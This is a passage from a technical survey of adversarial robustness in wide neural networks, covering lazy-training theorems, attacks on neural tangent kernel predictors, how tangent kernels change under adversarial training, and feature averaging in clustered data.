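The lower bound on the gradient comes entirely from the initial weights, so it is natural to ask what happens without the initial function. One can remove it by subtracting the untrained network's output from the trained network's, or by giving every hidden unit a twin with the same starting weights and the opposite sign aⱼ, so that the two cancel and the network's initial output is zero. The theorem doesn't cover the twin network, because its signs are not independent.

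The estimates in the proof then bound the gradient from above instead of from below. At a given input, the difference between the trained and untrained networks has a slope of at most about C₀/2, which does not grow with d. The proof of vulnerability therefore no longer applies, but this does not prove robustness, because the learned part can be steep by itself, as Dohmatob's bounds show for kernel models that fit noisy labels.

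Averaging the outputs of N independently initialised networks is a gentler version of the same remedy, since their random parts partly cancel. Suppose that d = 3,072, that the learned part has a score of 1 and a slope of 2 at some training input, and that the random part has zero value there but keeps its initial slope, perpendicular to the learned one. The linear estimate gives:

| Networks averaged | Slope | Distance to the boundary |
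| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| Initial function removed | 2 | 0.50 |

Once training converges, the random term is zero at the training inputs, but its slope there may not be, so even a perfectly fitted training image can have a decision boundary nearby.

Training can remove the slope only in directions that the data cover. In a two-layer network, gradient descent changes each weight vector by a weighted sum of training inputs, so if a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it never change. On 784-pixel images with a tenth of the pixels always black, the initial gradient over those pixels has a length of about 6. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, an attacker could change the score by 1 with a perturbation of length 0.16 to those pixels only.

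Wang and colleagues did not test networks with the initial function removed. Their shrunken images would suit such a test, because the digits vary in much the same way at every resolution. If the smallest perturbation, relative to the image's length, stopped shrinking as d grew, that would confirm the initial function as the cause. The theorem does not apply to kernel machines such as those that Yadav and colleagues attacked, or to kernel regression with the NTK, because neither has a random initial function.

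### Norms, data and weights that move farther

All the attack proofs measure perturbations in l2, but the linear estimate gives a similar answer under an l∞ budget. A normally distributed gradient has an l1 length of about 0.8√d times its l2 length, so at d = 3,072, changing each entry by about 0.023 times the root-mean-square entry flips a typical output. For pixels with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, that is about 2.9/255, well below the 8/255 budget used in many image attacks.

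The theorems hold for any fixed input or data distribution, as long as the weights are drawn independently of it. They therefore do not show which inputs or classes are harder to attack.

Wang and colleagues extend their theorem to networks whose weights are lazily trained weights multiplied by a positive constant, since this scaling never changes the sign of a ReLU network's output. The proof does not cover other networks whose weights move far from their initial values. In their experiments, allowing the weights to move further made the networks harder to attack. On 784-pixel inputs with a fixed attack length of 0.2, adversarially trained networks went from almost no robust accuracy to complete robustness against projected gradient descent when the allowed movement passed about 25/√m.

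Wang and colleagues' threshold doesn't establish their suggestion that robustness may require going beyond the lazy regime, because a movement of 25/√m is still lazy by their own definition, with C₀ = 25. At a width of 1,000, it is 2.8% of a weight vector's length, and the percentage is smaller for wider networks. A simpler explanation is that the learned part of the function became large enough to outweigh the initial function. At d = 784, the initial gradient has a length of about 20, so an attack of size 0.2 shifts the initial score by about 4, while weights that move by 25/√m can add up to 12.5 to the score. The theorem keeps C₀ constant as d grows, but at d = 784, a C₀ of 25 is not small compared with √d = 28.

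There is less evidence about fully trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, compared with the linear estimate of 1 unit for a random network. The theorem does not cover these networks, both because they were trained and because every hidden layer had 100 neurons, whereas the theorem requires layers that shrink. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether random networks stay nearly linear after training. Montanari and Wu cite one proof that does not assume lazy training, by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir in 2022. It shows that if gradient flow converges to a two-layer ReLU network that classifies all its training data correctly, that network is not robust. The proof applies only when there are at most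 about √d training examples, which is 55 for 32 × 32 colour images.

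## Experiments with the tangent kernels of real networks

In the lazy-training theorem, a wide network is vulnerable because of its random starting function, which kernel regression with the NTK does not have. Experiments published between 2021 and 2023 tested attacks on the NTK predictor itself, and measured how the tangent kernel of an ordinary network changes during training and whether the changed kernel is harder to fool.

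### An attack computed before training

The NTK prediction has a closed form, so its gradient has one too. Tsilivis and Kempe pass the prediction through a logistic function and apply cross-entropy loss, whose gradient always points along −y∇f. The one-step attack within an l∞ budget ε is then

x̃ = x − yε · sign(∇fₜ(x)), with ∇fₜ(x) = ∇Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηΘt)) Y,

where y is the label of x and Y is the vector of training labels. An attacker needs the training data and the architecture, but no trained weights.

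They tried the attack on two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, training only the first layer and using a small learning rate to stay near the lazy regime. The kernel of such a network is

Θ(x, z) = (½ − a/2π) x·z,

where a is the angle between x and z. The tasks were ten-class MNIST with ε = 0.3 and cars against aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Throughout training, the network's loss gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the kernel's. Perturbations computed from the kernel lowered the network's accuracy about as much as perturbations from the network's own gradient, and by the end of training both had driven robust accuracy to 0%. On MNIST, networks with different random seeds had almost identical gradients, all close to the kernel's, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks of the same architecture.

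Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted each network's initial output before measuring anything, so the random starting function cannot explain these failures, and the function that lazy training adds is fragile by itself. The MNIST result is not very informative, because its budget of 0.3 (about 77/255) is well above the 55/255 at which most of the kernel machines that Yadav and colleagues tested had already failed. The CIFAR-10 result uses a more common budget but covers only one pair of classes.

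### Features from the kernel's eigenvectors

Once training has converged, the prediction is Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹Y. Let vᵢ and μᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The prediction then splits into a sum of n functions,

fᵢ(x) = (1/μᵢ) Θ(x, X)vᵢ (vᵢ·Y),

and Tsilivis and Kempe call each one a feature. A feature is useful if it classifies held-out images better than chance, and robust if it keeps some of its accuracy under a one-step attack aimed at that feature alone. They examined the first 100 features for the kernels of several fully connected and convolutional architectures.

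The leading features were similar across architectures. For cars and aeroplanes, the fourth feature seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many other features were useful but had almost no robust accuracy, and their gradients looked like noise. The robust features mostly had large eigenvalues. Since gradient flow fits features with large eigenvalues first, a lazily trained network learns its robust features early and its fragile ones later, which would explain why robust accuracy falls while ordinary accuracy is still rising.

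The eigenvalue may matter because of its effect on the RKHS norm. As in ridge regression without a penalty, fitting labels along a direction with a small eigenvalue requires a large norm, and a function with a large norm can have steep slopes, though not necessarily.

A natural defence is to keep only the robust features. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by robustness and rebuilt the kernel matrix from the top r, for increasing values of r. In classifying cars against aeroplanes, this gave some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate r. On ten-class MNIST, they found no r that gave useful accuracy without losing robustness, and concluded that the robust features of a normally trained model are probably not enough.

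Part of the difficulty is that a sum of robust features need not be robust. Suppose two features have scores of 1 and −0.9 at some image, and the attacker can change each by at most 0.5. The attacker can't flip either sign, but the sum is only 0.1, and the attacker may be able to shift it by 1. The test also only kept or dropped whole features, whereas a ridge penalty would shrink the low-eigenvalue features gradually.

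### How the kernel changes during training

Outside the lazy regime, a network's tangent kernel drifts during training, and researchers call the kernel at a given moment the empirical NTK. To compare two kernel matrices A and B, researchers use

distance = 1 − Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖‖B‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is zero if A is a positive multiple of B, so it registers rotation but not growth.

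Tsilivis and Kempe trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, normally and adversarially. The tangent kernel rotated quickly at first in both cases. Under adversarial training it rotated farther but stopped after a few epochs, and its norm grew little. Under normal training its norm kept growing until it was orders of magnitude larger. Adversarial training also concentrated the kernel on its 20 largest eigenvalues, which in the fixed kernels had corresponded mostly to robust features.

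The difference in growth is hard to interpret, because multiplying Θ by a constant leaves the prediction Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹Y unchanged. The concentration is more relevant, but it depended on the attack used in training. On MNIST, training against a one-step attack gave a less concentrated kernel than normal training. Tsilivis and Kempe suspect that this was due to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones.

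If the tangent kernel stopped changing early, that would suggest that the rest of adversarial training is nearly linear. They tested this by replacing the CIFAR-10 network with its linear approximation after 0, 25 or 50 epochs and continuing adversarial training. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate, and the earlier they linearised, the wider the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy.

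*Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) followed the kernel of a much larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs under both normal training and adversarial training with l∞ perturbations of 4/255, but the two final kernels differed. Images produced to match the kernels' top eigenvectors looked like noise for the untrained network, showed hints of edges after normal training, and clearly resembled objects from particular classes after adversarial training.

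The kernel can start changing again after it has nearly stopped. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, a standard schedule for adversarial training. The kernel changed for about 10 epochs, stayed nearly still until epoch 100, and then changed sharply after the first cut.

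The results of the longer runs also conflict with two of the earlier findings. Loo and colleagues had found that adversarially trained kernels have a higher effective rank. This measure equals 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and n if all n eigenvalues are equal. Li and colleagues saw the same difference up to epoch 100, but after the cut the kernel of a normally trained network had about the same effective rank as those of two adversarially trained ones. They also report that normal and adversarial training produce the same kernel in the early phase, and that the kernels diverge only after the cut.

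If so, generating adversarial examples early in training is wasted effort. Li and colleagues therefore trained on clean images first and switched to adversarial training later. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with a variant called TE, which avoids the loss of robustness that often occurs late in adversarial training. Robust accuracy is measured at a perturbation size of 8/255 with the full AutoAttack suite.

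| Clean epochs before the switch | Training time (seconds) | Accuracy, unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18,000 | 81.9% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 11,500 | 81.2% | 49.0% |
| 140 | 8,900 | 81.4% | 47.2% |
| 160 | 7,600 | 78.3% | 43.2% |

Delaying adversarial training to epoch 100 saved more than a third of the training time and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points. This result holds even if the kernel doesn't explain it. Other results from the same work suggest that the kernel's exact form matters little. Drawing the initial weights from a normal rather than a uniform distribution led to a different final kernel but similar accuracy, with and without an attack.

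All of these measurements come from small samples, 500 images in the two ResNet-18 studies and a single batch of about 250 in the other. The full kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 has 500,000 rows and columns, one for each pair of image and class, and its 250 billion entries take a terabyte in single precision. A sample of 500 images gives only 500 eigenvectors per class, so it may miss many of the directions with small eigenvalues, where the fragile features tend to be.

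### Training on a frozen kernel

To separate the kernel's effect from that of later training, Loo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for up to 100 epochs and froze its kernel by replacing the network with its linear approximation in the weights. They subtracted the network's output at that point, so the model's output started at zero and only the kernel carried over. They then trained this "centred" model for another 100 epochs, either on clean images or adversarially. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

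| Source of the frozen kernel | Clean training: unchanged images | Clean training: attacked images | Adversarial training: unchanged images | Adversarial training: attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 34.1 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| Normally trained network | 85.1 | 41.4 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Adversarially trained network | 79.7 | 55.5 | 81.2 | 57.5 |

Adversarially training the network without freezing its kernel gave 81.6% clean accuracy and 51.8% robust accuracy. A model trained only on clean images with that network's kernel was therefore slightly more robust than the network itself. Freezing the kernel after only 10 epochs of adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 62.1%.

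More surprisingly, a normally trained network has almost no robust accuracy, yet its final kernel supported 41.4% after clean training (with a large spread of about 10 points across three runs). Loo and colleagues' explanation is that the network does most of its fitting before its kernel becomes robust. Its output accumulates contributions from the kernels it has had at every stage of training, and by about epoch 30 it has fitted nearly all the training data, so the later, robust kernel contributes little.

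Robust accuracy depended on keeping the kernel fixed. Continuing with ordinary gradient descent after 10 epochs gave a robust accuracy of about 45% instead of 62.1%, although the kernel moved by a distance of only 0.01 to 0.03. Adversarial examples built from the untrained network's kernel did not fool the fully trained networks at all. Attacks from the initial kernel, which worked well for Tsilivis and Kempe, probably need a target network close to the lazy regime.

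The 76.2% in the table is the most striking figure and the least secure. Loo and colleagues used only PGD, and they warn that nobody has shown it to be effective against linearised networks. There is a specific reason for concern. For a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units, the centred model is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ (δⱼ·x), summed over the units with wⱼ·x > 0,

where wⱼ is a unit's weight vector when the kernel was frozen, aⱼ its output sign, and δⱼ the later change in its weights. If a perturbation switches unit j on, its term jumps from zero to aⱼ(δⱼ·x). The gradient does not register such jumps, so PGD cannot exploit them deliberately.

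The infinitely wide version indicates how much of the slope this might miss. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 30 degrees, the jumps account for about 40% of the rate at which the kernel value changes as one input turns towards the other, and the share is larger at smaller angles. Nobody knows how much of the slope the jumps account for in a linearised ResNet-18, which also uses ReLU units, but a gradient-free attack would help to measure it.

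The comparison with adversarial training also has a weak baseline. At 8/255, Loo and colleagues report robust accuracy of 35.8% for the adversarially trained network and 49.2% for clean training on its kernel. Li and colleagues trained the same architecture adversarially for longer, using the TE variant, and reached 50.5% at the same budget against a stronger attack.

### Adversarial training at infinite width

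Networks often lose robustness on test images if adversarial training continues for too long, which researchers call robust overfitting. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, offer an explanation based on the infinite-width limit. They prove that, under their model of the attack, an adversarially trained wide network also behaves like its linear approximation. With squared error, its average prediction after time t is

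fₜ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−ΘΞ(t))) Y.

Normal training has the same formula with t in place of Ξ(t), which is a diagonal matrix with one entry per training example,

Ξᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(cᵢ(s)) ds,

where exp(cᵢ(s)) is the factor by which the attack multiplies the model's error on example i at time s. Each example in effect has its own clock. If the attack doubles the error on an example, the clock for that example runs twice as fast. As t grows, every clock reading goes to infinity, the exponential term vanishes, and the prediction becomes Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹Y, exactly as after normal training. The robustness that adversarial training had added is then gone.

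This conclusion depends on how Fu and Wang model the attack. They replace the perturbation budget with gradient ascent that starts at the clean image and has a limited step size. This attack multiplies the existing error, so it does nothing to an example that the model already fits perfectly. A standard PGD attack starts from a random point within a fixed budget, so it can raise the loss even on such an example, and training against it need not reach the same solution as normal training. In practice the decline is only partial, and the networks of Loo and colleagues still had 51.8% robust accuracy after 100 epochs of adversarial training.

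The formula also suggests an algorithm, Adv-NTK, which treats the clock readings as adjustable parameters. Fu and Wang computed the kernel on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tuned the readings to lower the error on attacked versions of 2,000 other images. They compared the tuned predictor with the unmodified NTK predictor and with adversarially trained finite networks. The table shows some of the robust accuracies under PGD at 8/255, in per cent.

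| Architecture | Finite network, adversarially trained | NTK | Adv-NTK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, depth 3 | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Fully connected, depth 5 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| Fully connected, depth 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Convolutional, depth 3 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 26.8 |
| Convolutional, depth 10 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 |

Always guessing the same class would score 10%, so training evidently failed for the finite networks of depth 10, and outperforming them means little. The comparison between the last two columns is more useful because both models use the same fixed kernel, and Adv-NTK changes only how closely it fits each training label. Some of the NTK's fragility on photographs therefore comes from fitting every label exactly, although even the best Adv-NTK model misclassified nearly three quarters of the attacked images.

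### Shift invariance

Without adversarial training, the convolutional kernels were less robust than the fully connected ones at all five depths that Fu and Wang tested. One possible reason is shift invariance, which convolutional networks have to varying degrees. A shift-invariant classifier gives an image the same label when its contents move horizontally or vertically. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one training image per class in which this property brings the decision boundary much closer to the images.

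One image has a white dot (+1) on a grey background of zeros, and the other has a black dot (−1). The two images are 2 apart, so a linear classifier can put its boundary at a distance of 1 from each. Now require the classifier to give every shifted copy the same label, with shifts wrapping around at the edges. For a weight vector w of length 1 and an image x with d pixels, the average of w·x over all shifts is

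(Σⱼ wⱼ/√d)(Σⱼ xⱼ/√d).

The first factor is at most 1, which it reaches when all the weights are equal. A shift-invariant linear classifier can therefore do no better than compare total brightness. The dots make the second factor only ±1/√d, so each image is 1/√d from the boundary, or 0.036 for a 28 × 28 image.

The same thing happens with tangent kernels. The two images are x and −x, so by symmetry the kernel predictor at an input z is a multiple of Θ(z, x) − Θ(z, −x). With the two-layer kernel given earlier, the terms that contain the angle cancel, leaving z·x/2. The fully connected kernel therefore gives the linear classifier with a distance of 1. Singla and colleagues prove that the kernel of a two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions also gives a linear boundary, but this one is always the brightness boundary. In their experiments with finite networks, the distance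 to an adversarial example was likewise close to 1 for a fully connected network and shrank roughly like 1/√d for a convolutional one.

Real images differ in more than brightness, so the effect could be smaller for them. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with fully shift-invariant convolutional ones. Both had similar accuracy on unchanged images, but the fully connected networks were more robust to l2 and l∞ attacks, especially at large budgets. Making a convolutional network less shift-invariant also made it more robust. This is better evidence that shift invariance reduces robustness than the comparison between architectures, because fewer other things change.

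In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ResNet and VGG, which are fairly shift-invariant, were less robust than AlexNet, fully connected networks and transformers. These architectures also differ in depth, normalisation and accuracy, any of which could contribute. In tests on synthetic data, shift invariance reduced robustness when it spread the training data over more dimensions. In at least one simple example, however, extra dimensions did not reduce robustness unless they also narrowed the gap between the classes.

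## Whether learning features causes vulnerability

The claim that feature learning causes adversarial vulnerability can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that learning features causes vulnerability could mean that feature learning is necessary, so that a model with a fixed kernel would have no adversarial examples. A single fixed-kernel model is enough to refute this if small perturbations can fool it without changing the correct answer. The attacks by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, and by Tsilivis and Kempe on nearly lazy networks, have already refuted it.

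It could also mean that feature learning is sufficient for vulnerability, so that every model that learns features is vulnerable even when a robust classifier exists. A single robust model that learns features would refute this claim, and proving it would take more than a theorem about one kind of data.

The weakest claim is that feature learning changes the size and direction of a vulnerability that exists anyway. Testing it requires varying the amount of feature learning while holding the data, the loss and the accuracy on unperturbed inputs fixed, and attacking every version equally well. Few experiments come close.

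### Three ways of training on one task

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compared random features, the NTK and fully trained networks on the same regression problem. The input x has d independent standard normal coordinates, and the target is

f*(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B),

where B is a d × d matrix with no negative eigenvalues and tr(B) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The learner has unlimited data, so the results don't depend on label noise or small samples, unlike Dohmatob's earlier bounds. The number of hidden units m grows in proportion to d.

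They measured the normalised test error E, which is the mean squared error divided by the error of always predicting zero. They also measured the normalised gradient energy G, which is the model's Dirichlet energy divided by the target's, so a model with G = 1 is as steep as the target.

The fully trained network is a sum of squares, Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)², plus a constant. Stochastic gradient descent brings it to the best approximation of B that m units can represent, which keeps the m largest eigenvalues λₖ of B. Therefore

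G = (λ₁² + … + λₘ²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) and E = 1 − G.

If B is the identity matrix and m = d/2, the network keeps half of the d equal eigenvalues, so E and G are both 0.5.

The random-feature model draws its directions wⱼ from a normal distribution with covariance Γ and trains only the output weights. For the activation t² − 1, the general formula reduces to

G = tr(BΓ)² / [‖B‖² (‖Γ‖² + 1/m)] and E = 1 − G,

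where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. (A corollary in the paper gives a different expression for this activation, which does not follow from the general theorem.) As m/d grows, G approaches α², where α = tr(BΓ)/(‖B‖‖Γ‖) measures how well the random directions match the target. The model can learn the target fully only if Γ is proportional to B.

For the NTK without its initial function, let ρ be the smaller of m/d and 1, and let β = tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²), which equals 1 when B is a multiple of the identity. The published formulas are

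E = (1 − ρ)²(1 − β) + (1 − ρ)β
G = (ρ + ρ²)/2 + (ρ − ρ²)β/2.

At β = 1 these become E = 1 − ρ and G = ρ, which again add up to 1.

Dohmatob and Bietti describe E + G = 1 as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The equation follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Each model finds the function closest to the target within some set, and the error is perpendicular to the fit, so the fit's variance and the error add up to the target's variance. The Dirichlet energy of a centred quadratic function is always twice its variance, so G is the share of the target's variance that the model captures, and E is the share that it misses. Their sum must therefore be 1 for every β, and the published NTK formula for G seems to be wrong when β is less than 1. For β = 0 and ρ = 0.5, it gives 0.375 instead of 0.75.

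In the next table, G = 1 − E, m = d/2 and Γ is a multiple of the identity. In the second target, B has d/2 equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero.

| Model | E, all directions matter | G | E, half the directions matter | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| NTK | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Random features | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The network that learns features is the steepest model on the second target only because it has learned the target exactly. No model in the table is steeper than the target, and moving the input also changes the correct answer. One can instead measure the slope of the error f − f*, which ignores changes in the prediction that match changes in the correct answer. Its normalised energy equals E, by the same argument as before. So by this measure the fully trained network is the most robust model on the second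 target and ties with the NTK on the first.

Gradient energy is also not the same as attack success. Dohmatob and Bietti justify using gradient energy by showing that, for a small l2 budget δ, the mean squared value of the largest change in the output is about δ² times the energy. They ran no attacks, and a regression task has no decision boundary to cross.

### The initial function

A lazily trained network also keeps its random initial function. In a separate theorem, Dohmatob and Bietti added this function to the NTK model and found that the average test error stays the same but G rises by (1 + ‖Γ‖²)/‖B‖². If ‖B‖ = 1 and ‖Γ‖ is small, the increase is about 1, which doubles the energy of a network wide enough to learn the target. In one of their simulations, B was the identity divided by d = 450, which makes the increase 451. The theorem agrees with the lazy-training theorem of Wang and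 colleagues, whose attack also exploits the initial weights.

However, training in this setup seems able to remove the initial function completely. That function is Σⱼ zⱼ(wⱼ·x)², where the zⱼ are random output weights, and the linearised model can add 2 Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)(aⱼ·x) for any vectors aⱼ. Choosing aⱼ = −zⱼwⱼ/2 cancels the initial function exactly. With unlimited data, the best fit and its gradient energy should then be the same with or without the initial function. Yet the reported simulations, which use a million samples, match the theorem, and the reason is not clear from the definitions.

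In an appendix, they consider a different case, lazy training of only the output layer. As one would expect, the initial function disappears if training runs to the end, while a ridge penalty, which they treat as a stand-in for early stopping, preserves part of it and increases both test error and gradient energy. So the initial function probably adds vulnerability when training stops early or the data don't cover some directions, but not in every lazily trained network.

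Full training can raise or lower the gradient energy. With quadratic activations, the energy is proportional to 1 + ‖Γ‖² for a random network and to ‖B‖² for a fully trained network with enough units. Training therefore makes the function flatter if the target is small and steeper if it is large.

### Averaging features

A stronger argument that feature learning adds vulnerability comes from data on which a robust network exists but gradient descent finds a fragile one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied such data in *Feature Averaging*. (This Li is not the author of the tangent-kernel study of ResNet-18.) The inputs form k clusters, with half or nearly half of the clusters in each class. The cluster centres μⱼ are perpendicular to each other and have length √d, and each input is a centre plus standard normal noise.

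A robust two-layer ReLU network can use one hidden unit per cluster. Starting from small random weights, gradient descent instead gives all the hidden units of one class nearly the same weight vector, which points towards the average of that class's centres. Up to a constant factor, the network computes

f(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μⱼ·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μⱼ·x),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are sums over the clusters of each class. At a centre μ₁ of the positive class, f = d. An attacker can move the input by

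δ = −(1/k)(Σ₊ μⱼ − Σ₋ μⱼ),

which lowers the first term to d/2 and raises the second to d/2, so the score is zero. This perturbation has length √(d/k). It succeeds because it moves the input slightly away from every centre of its own class and slightly towards every centre of the other class, and the averaged units add up all these small changes.

Whether feature learning causes this depends on what it is compared with. The table gives the distance from a cluster centre to the decision boundary for d = 3,072 and k = 10, ignoring the noise. The fixed kernels fit the ten centres exactly.

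| Classifier | Learns features | Distance to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained on two classes | yes | 17.5 |
| Linear kernel | no | 17.5 |
| NTK of a two-layer ReLU network | no | about 27 |
| Narrow Gaussian kernel | no | about 39 |
| Network trained on cluster labels | yes | up to about 39 |

No classifier can achieve a distance greater than 39 at every centre, because centres of opposite classes are only 78 apart. The feature-averaging network is as fragile as a linear kernel machine, which learns no features, and more fragile than the other two kernels. For large k, the NTK's distance is about 2√(d/k), so feature learning reduces the distance by at most a factor of about two compared with the NTK. The narrow Gaussian kernel avoids this fragility because it effectively compares the input with the nearest centre.

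Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches the averaging solution in a finite number of steps, and that robust accuracy is then close to zero at budgets of order √(d/k). The proof assumes that the output weights are fixed, that d is at least of order k¹⁰, and that the number of training examples is at least of order k⁷. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions. But in their simulations, the same averaging occurred with 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

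The result builds on work about implicit bias, the tendency of gradient descent to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. According to Li and colleagues, Frei and colleagues proved in 2023 that a two-layer ReLU network trained indefinitely on clustered data of this kind can classify nearly all inputs correctly and still fail under perturbations of order √(d/k), even though another network withstands perturbations of order √d. That work extended the 2022 theorem of Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir from separate points to clusters. The 2023 proof describes the limit of training once the network classifies all its training data correctly, whereas the newer proof follows training from the start.

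Averaging alone would not explain very small adversarial perturbations. With k clusters, the perturbation is 1/√k of the length of a cluster centre, or 32% for ten clusters. Reaching the 1.8% typical of a random network with 3,072 inputs would take about 3,000 clusters, nearly one per input dimension.

### Learning the features separately

On the same clusters, a network can also learn features without becoming vulnerable. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict which of the k clusters each input came from, then combined the k probabilities into a two-class prediction. They proved that each hidden unit aligns with a single cluster centre, and that robust accuracy is close to 100% for perturbations of size up to order √d. Training on cluster labels doesn't guarantee robustness by itself. Another network, with the class average added to each unit, also identifies every cluster correctly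 but is fragile, and gradient descent finds the robust network instead.

They tested the idea on real images by training ResNet-18 networks either on two combined classes or on the original ten. The two-class task was odd against even digits for MNIST, and the first five classes against the last five for CIFAR-10. After they converted the ten outputs into a two-class score, the networks trained on ten labels kept more of their accuracy under l2 PGD attacks as the budget grew. More detailed labels do not remove the problem, though. Ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 networks are still very fragile, perhaps because a label such as "dog" covers many clusters.

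The activation function matters too. In a 2024 paper, Min and Vidal conjectured that ReLU networks end up at the class average, and Li and colleagues proved a version of that conjecture. Min and Vidal also argued in that paper that a network with a polynomial version of the ReLU becomes robust on clustered data under the same kind of training. This may be because the polynomial shrinks small responses (cubing turns 0.1 into 0.001), so an attacker gains much less from many small changes.

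### Mixed and overlapping features

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed a related explanation of why adversarial training works, called feature purification. They argue that ordinary training leaves each hidden unit with small amounts of many features besides the one it mainly detects, and that adversarial training removes most of these extra features.

Suppose a unit's weight vector is one feature direction plus 0.02 times each of 3,000 others, where all the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. An ordinary input that contains ten of the other features, with random signs, changes the unit's response by about 0.02 × √10 = 0.06, so the mixture hardly affects accuracy. But the mixture has length 0.02 × √3,000 = 1.1, which gives an attacker a new direction in which a perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,000 features, changes the response by 1.1.

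Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that, for their data, an adversarially trained network can withstand perturbations that the NTK cannot. This suggests that feature learning makes robustness possible on such data, though only with adversarial training. In their frozen-kernel experiments, Loo and colleagues likewise found that the learned kernels were much more robust than the kernel of the untrained network.

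Gorton and Lewis and, separately, Stevinson and colleagues proposed in 2025 that superposition makes networks vulnerable. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has hidden dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. Suppose it stores n features as random directions of length 1 in h dimensions and reads out one of them by an inner product. A unit change in another feature moves the readout by about 1/√h, and the steepest slope of the readout is about

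√(1 + (n − 1)/h).

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this is 3.3, compared with 1 if every feature had its own dimension.

The directions in this calculation are random, so a fixed random projection into 1,000 dimensions would be equally vulnerable. The overlap comes from compressing the features, whether or not the network learned its directions. To attribute the vulnerability to feature learning, one would have to show that training packs features more tightly, or in more exploitable directions, than a fixed representation of the same size. Superposition also can't be the only cause, because a linear support vector machine has no hidden layer and is still vulnerable.

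### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial vulnerability comes from the data, because training for accuracy favors patterns that predict the label even if they are fragile. To test this, they changed images slightly so that a network assigned them to another class, labeled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered test images much better than chance, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

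On this view, kernel machines and neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason. This fits Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that a fixed NTK has many useful but fragile features. But different models can rely on different fragile patterns. Loo and colleagues found that adversarial examples built from the untrained network's kernel did not fool the fully trained networks at all, so training had at least changed which perturbations fool the network.

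The explanation doesn't apply to the cluster data. Each cluster centre is a robust feature, and the network is fragile because of how it combines them. So fragile patterns in the data can't be the whole explanation, even if they are the main cause of vulnerability for photographs.

### Adding feature learning to a kernel machine

The recursive feature machine allows a more direct test. It starts as ordinary kernel ridge regression, and each further round adds feature learning by refitting the matrix M, while the loss and the base kernel stay the same. With a Gaussian kernel and a diagonal M, a diagonal entry of 4 halves the length scale in that direction, and an entry of 1/4 doubles it.

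Yadav and colleagues tuned recursive feature machines with up to five rounds and found that they kept nearly all of the base kernel's robustness. On the ten-class versions of KMNIST and QMNIST, ordinary ridge regression was more robust than these machines under every attack type and budget. On FashionMNIST the two were close, and their curves overlapped in the image-by-image comparison. The overlap is weak evidence if tuning chose a machine that had learned little. On the two-class problems, the recursive feature machines were almost always more robust than the fully connected networks.

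More rounds lowered the robust accuracy of machines with a Laplacian kernel. In two-class problems, ridge regression was often the more robust model when feature learning had improved accuracy on unchanged images. Both findings suggest that, on these datasets, the matrix M helps the classifier partly by making it more sensitive to directions an attacker can use.

Feature learning helped most on SVHN, where a recursive feature machine with a Gaussian kernel was the best model. Yadav and colleagues also compared this machine with its base kernel at the same length scale of 0.05. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

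| l∞ budget | Base Gaussian kernel | After feature learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
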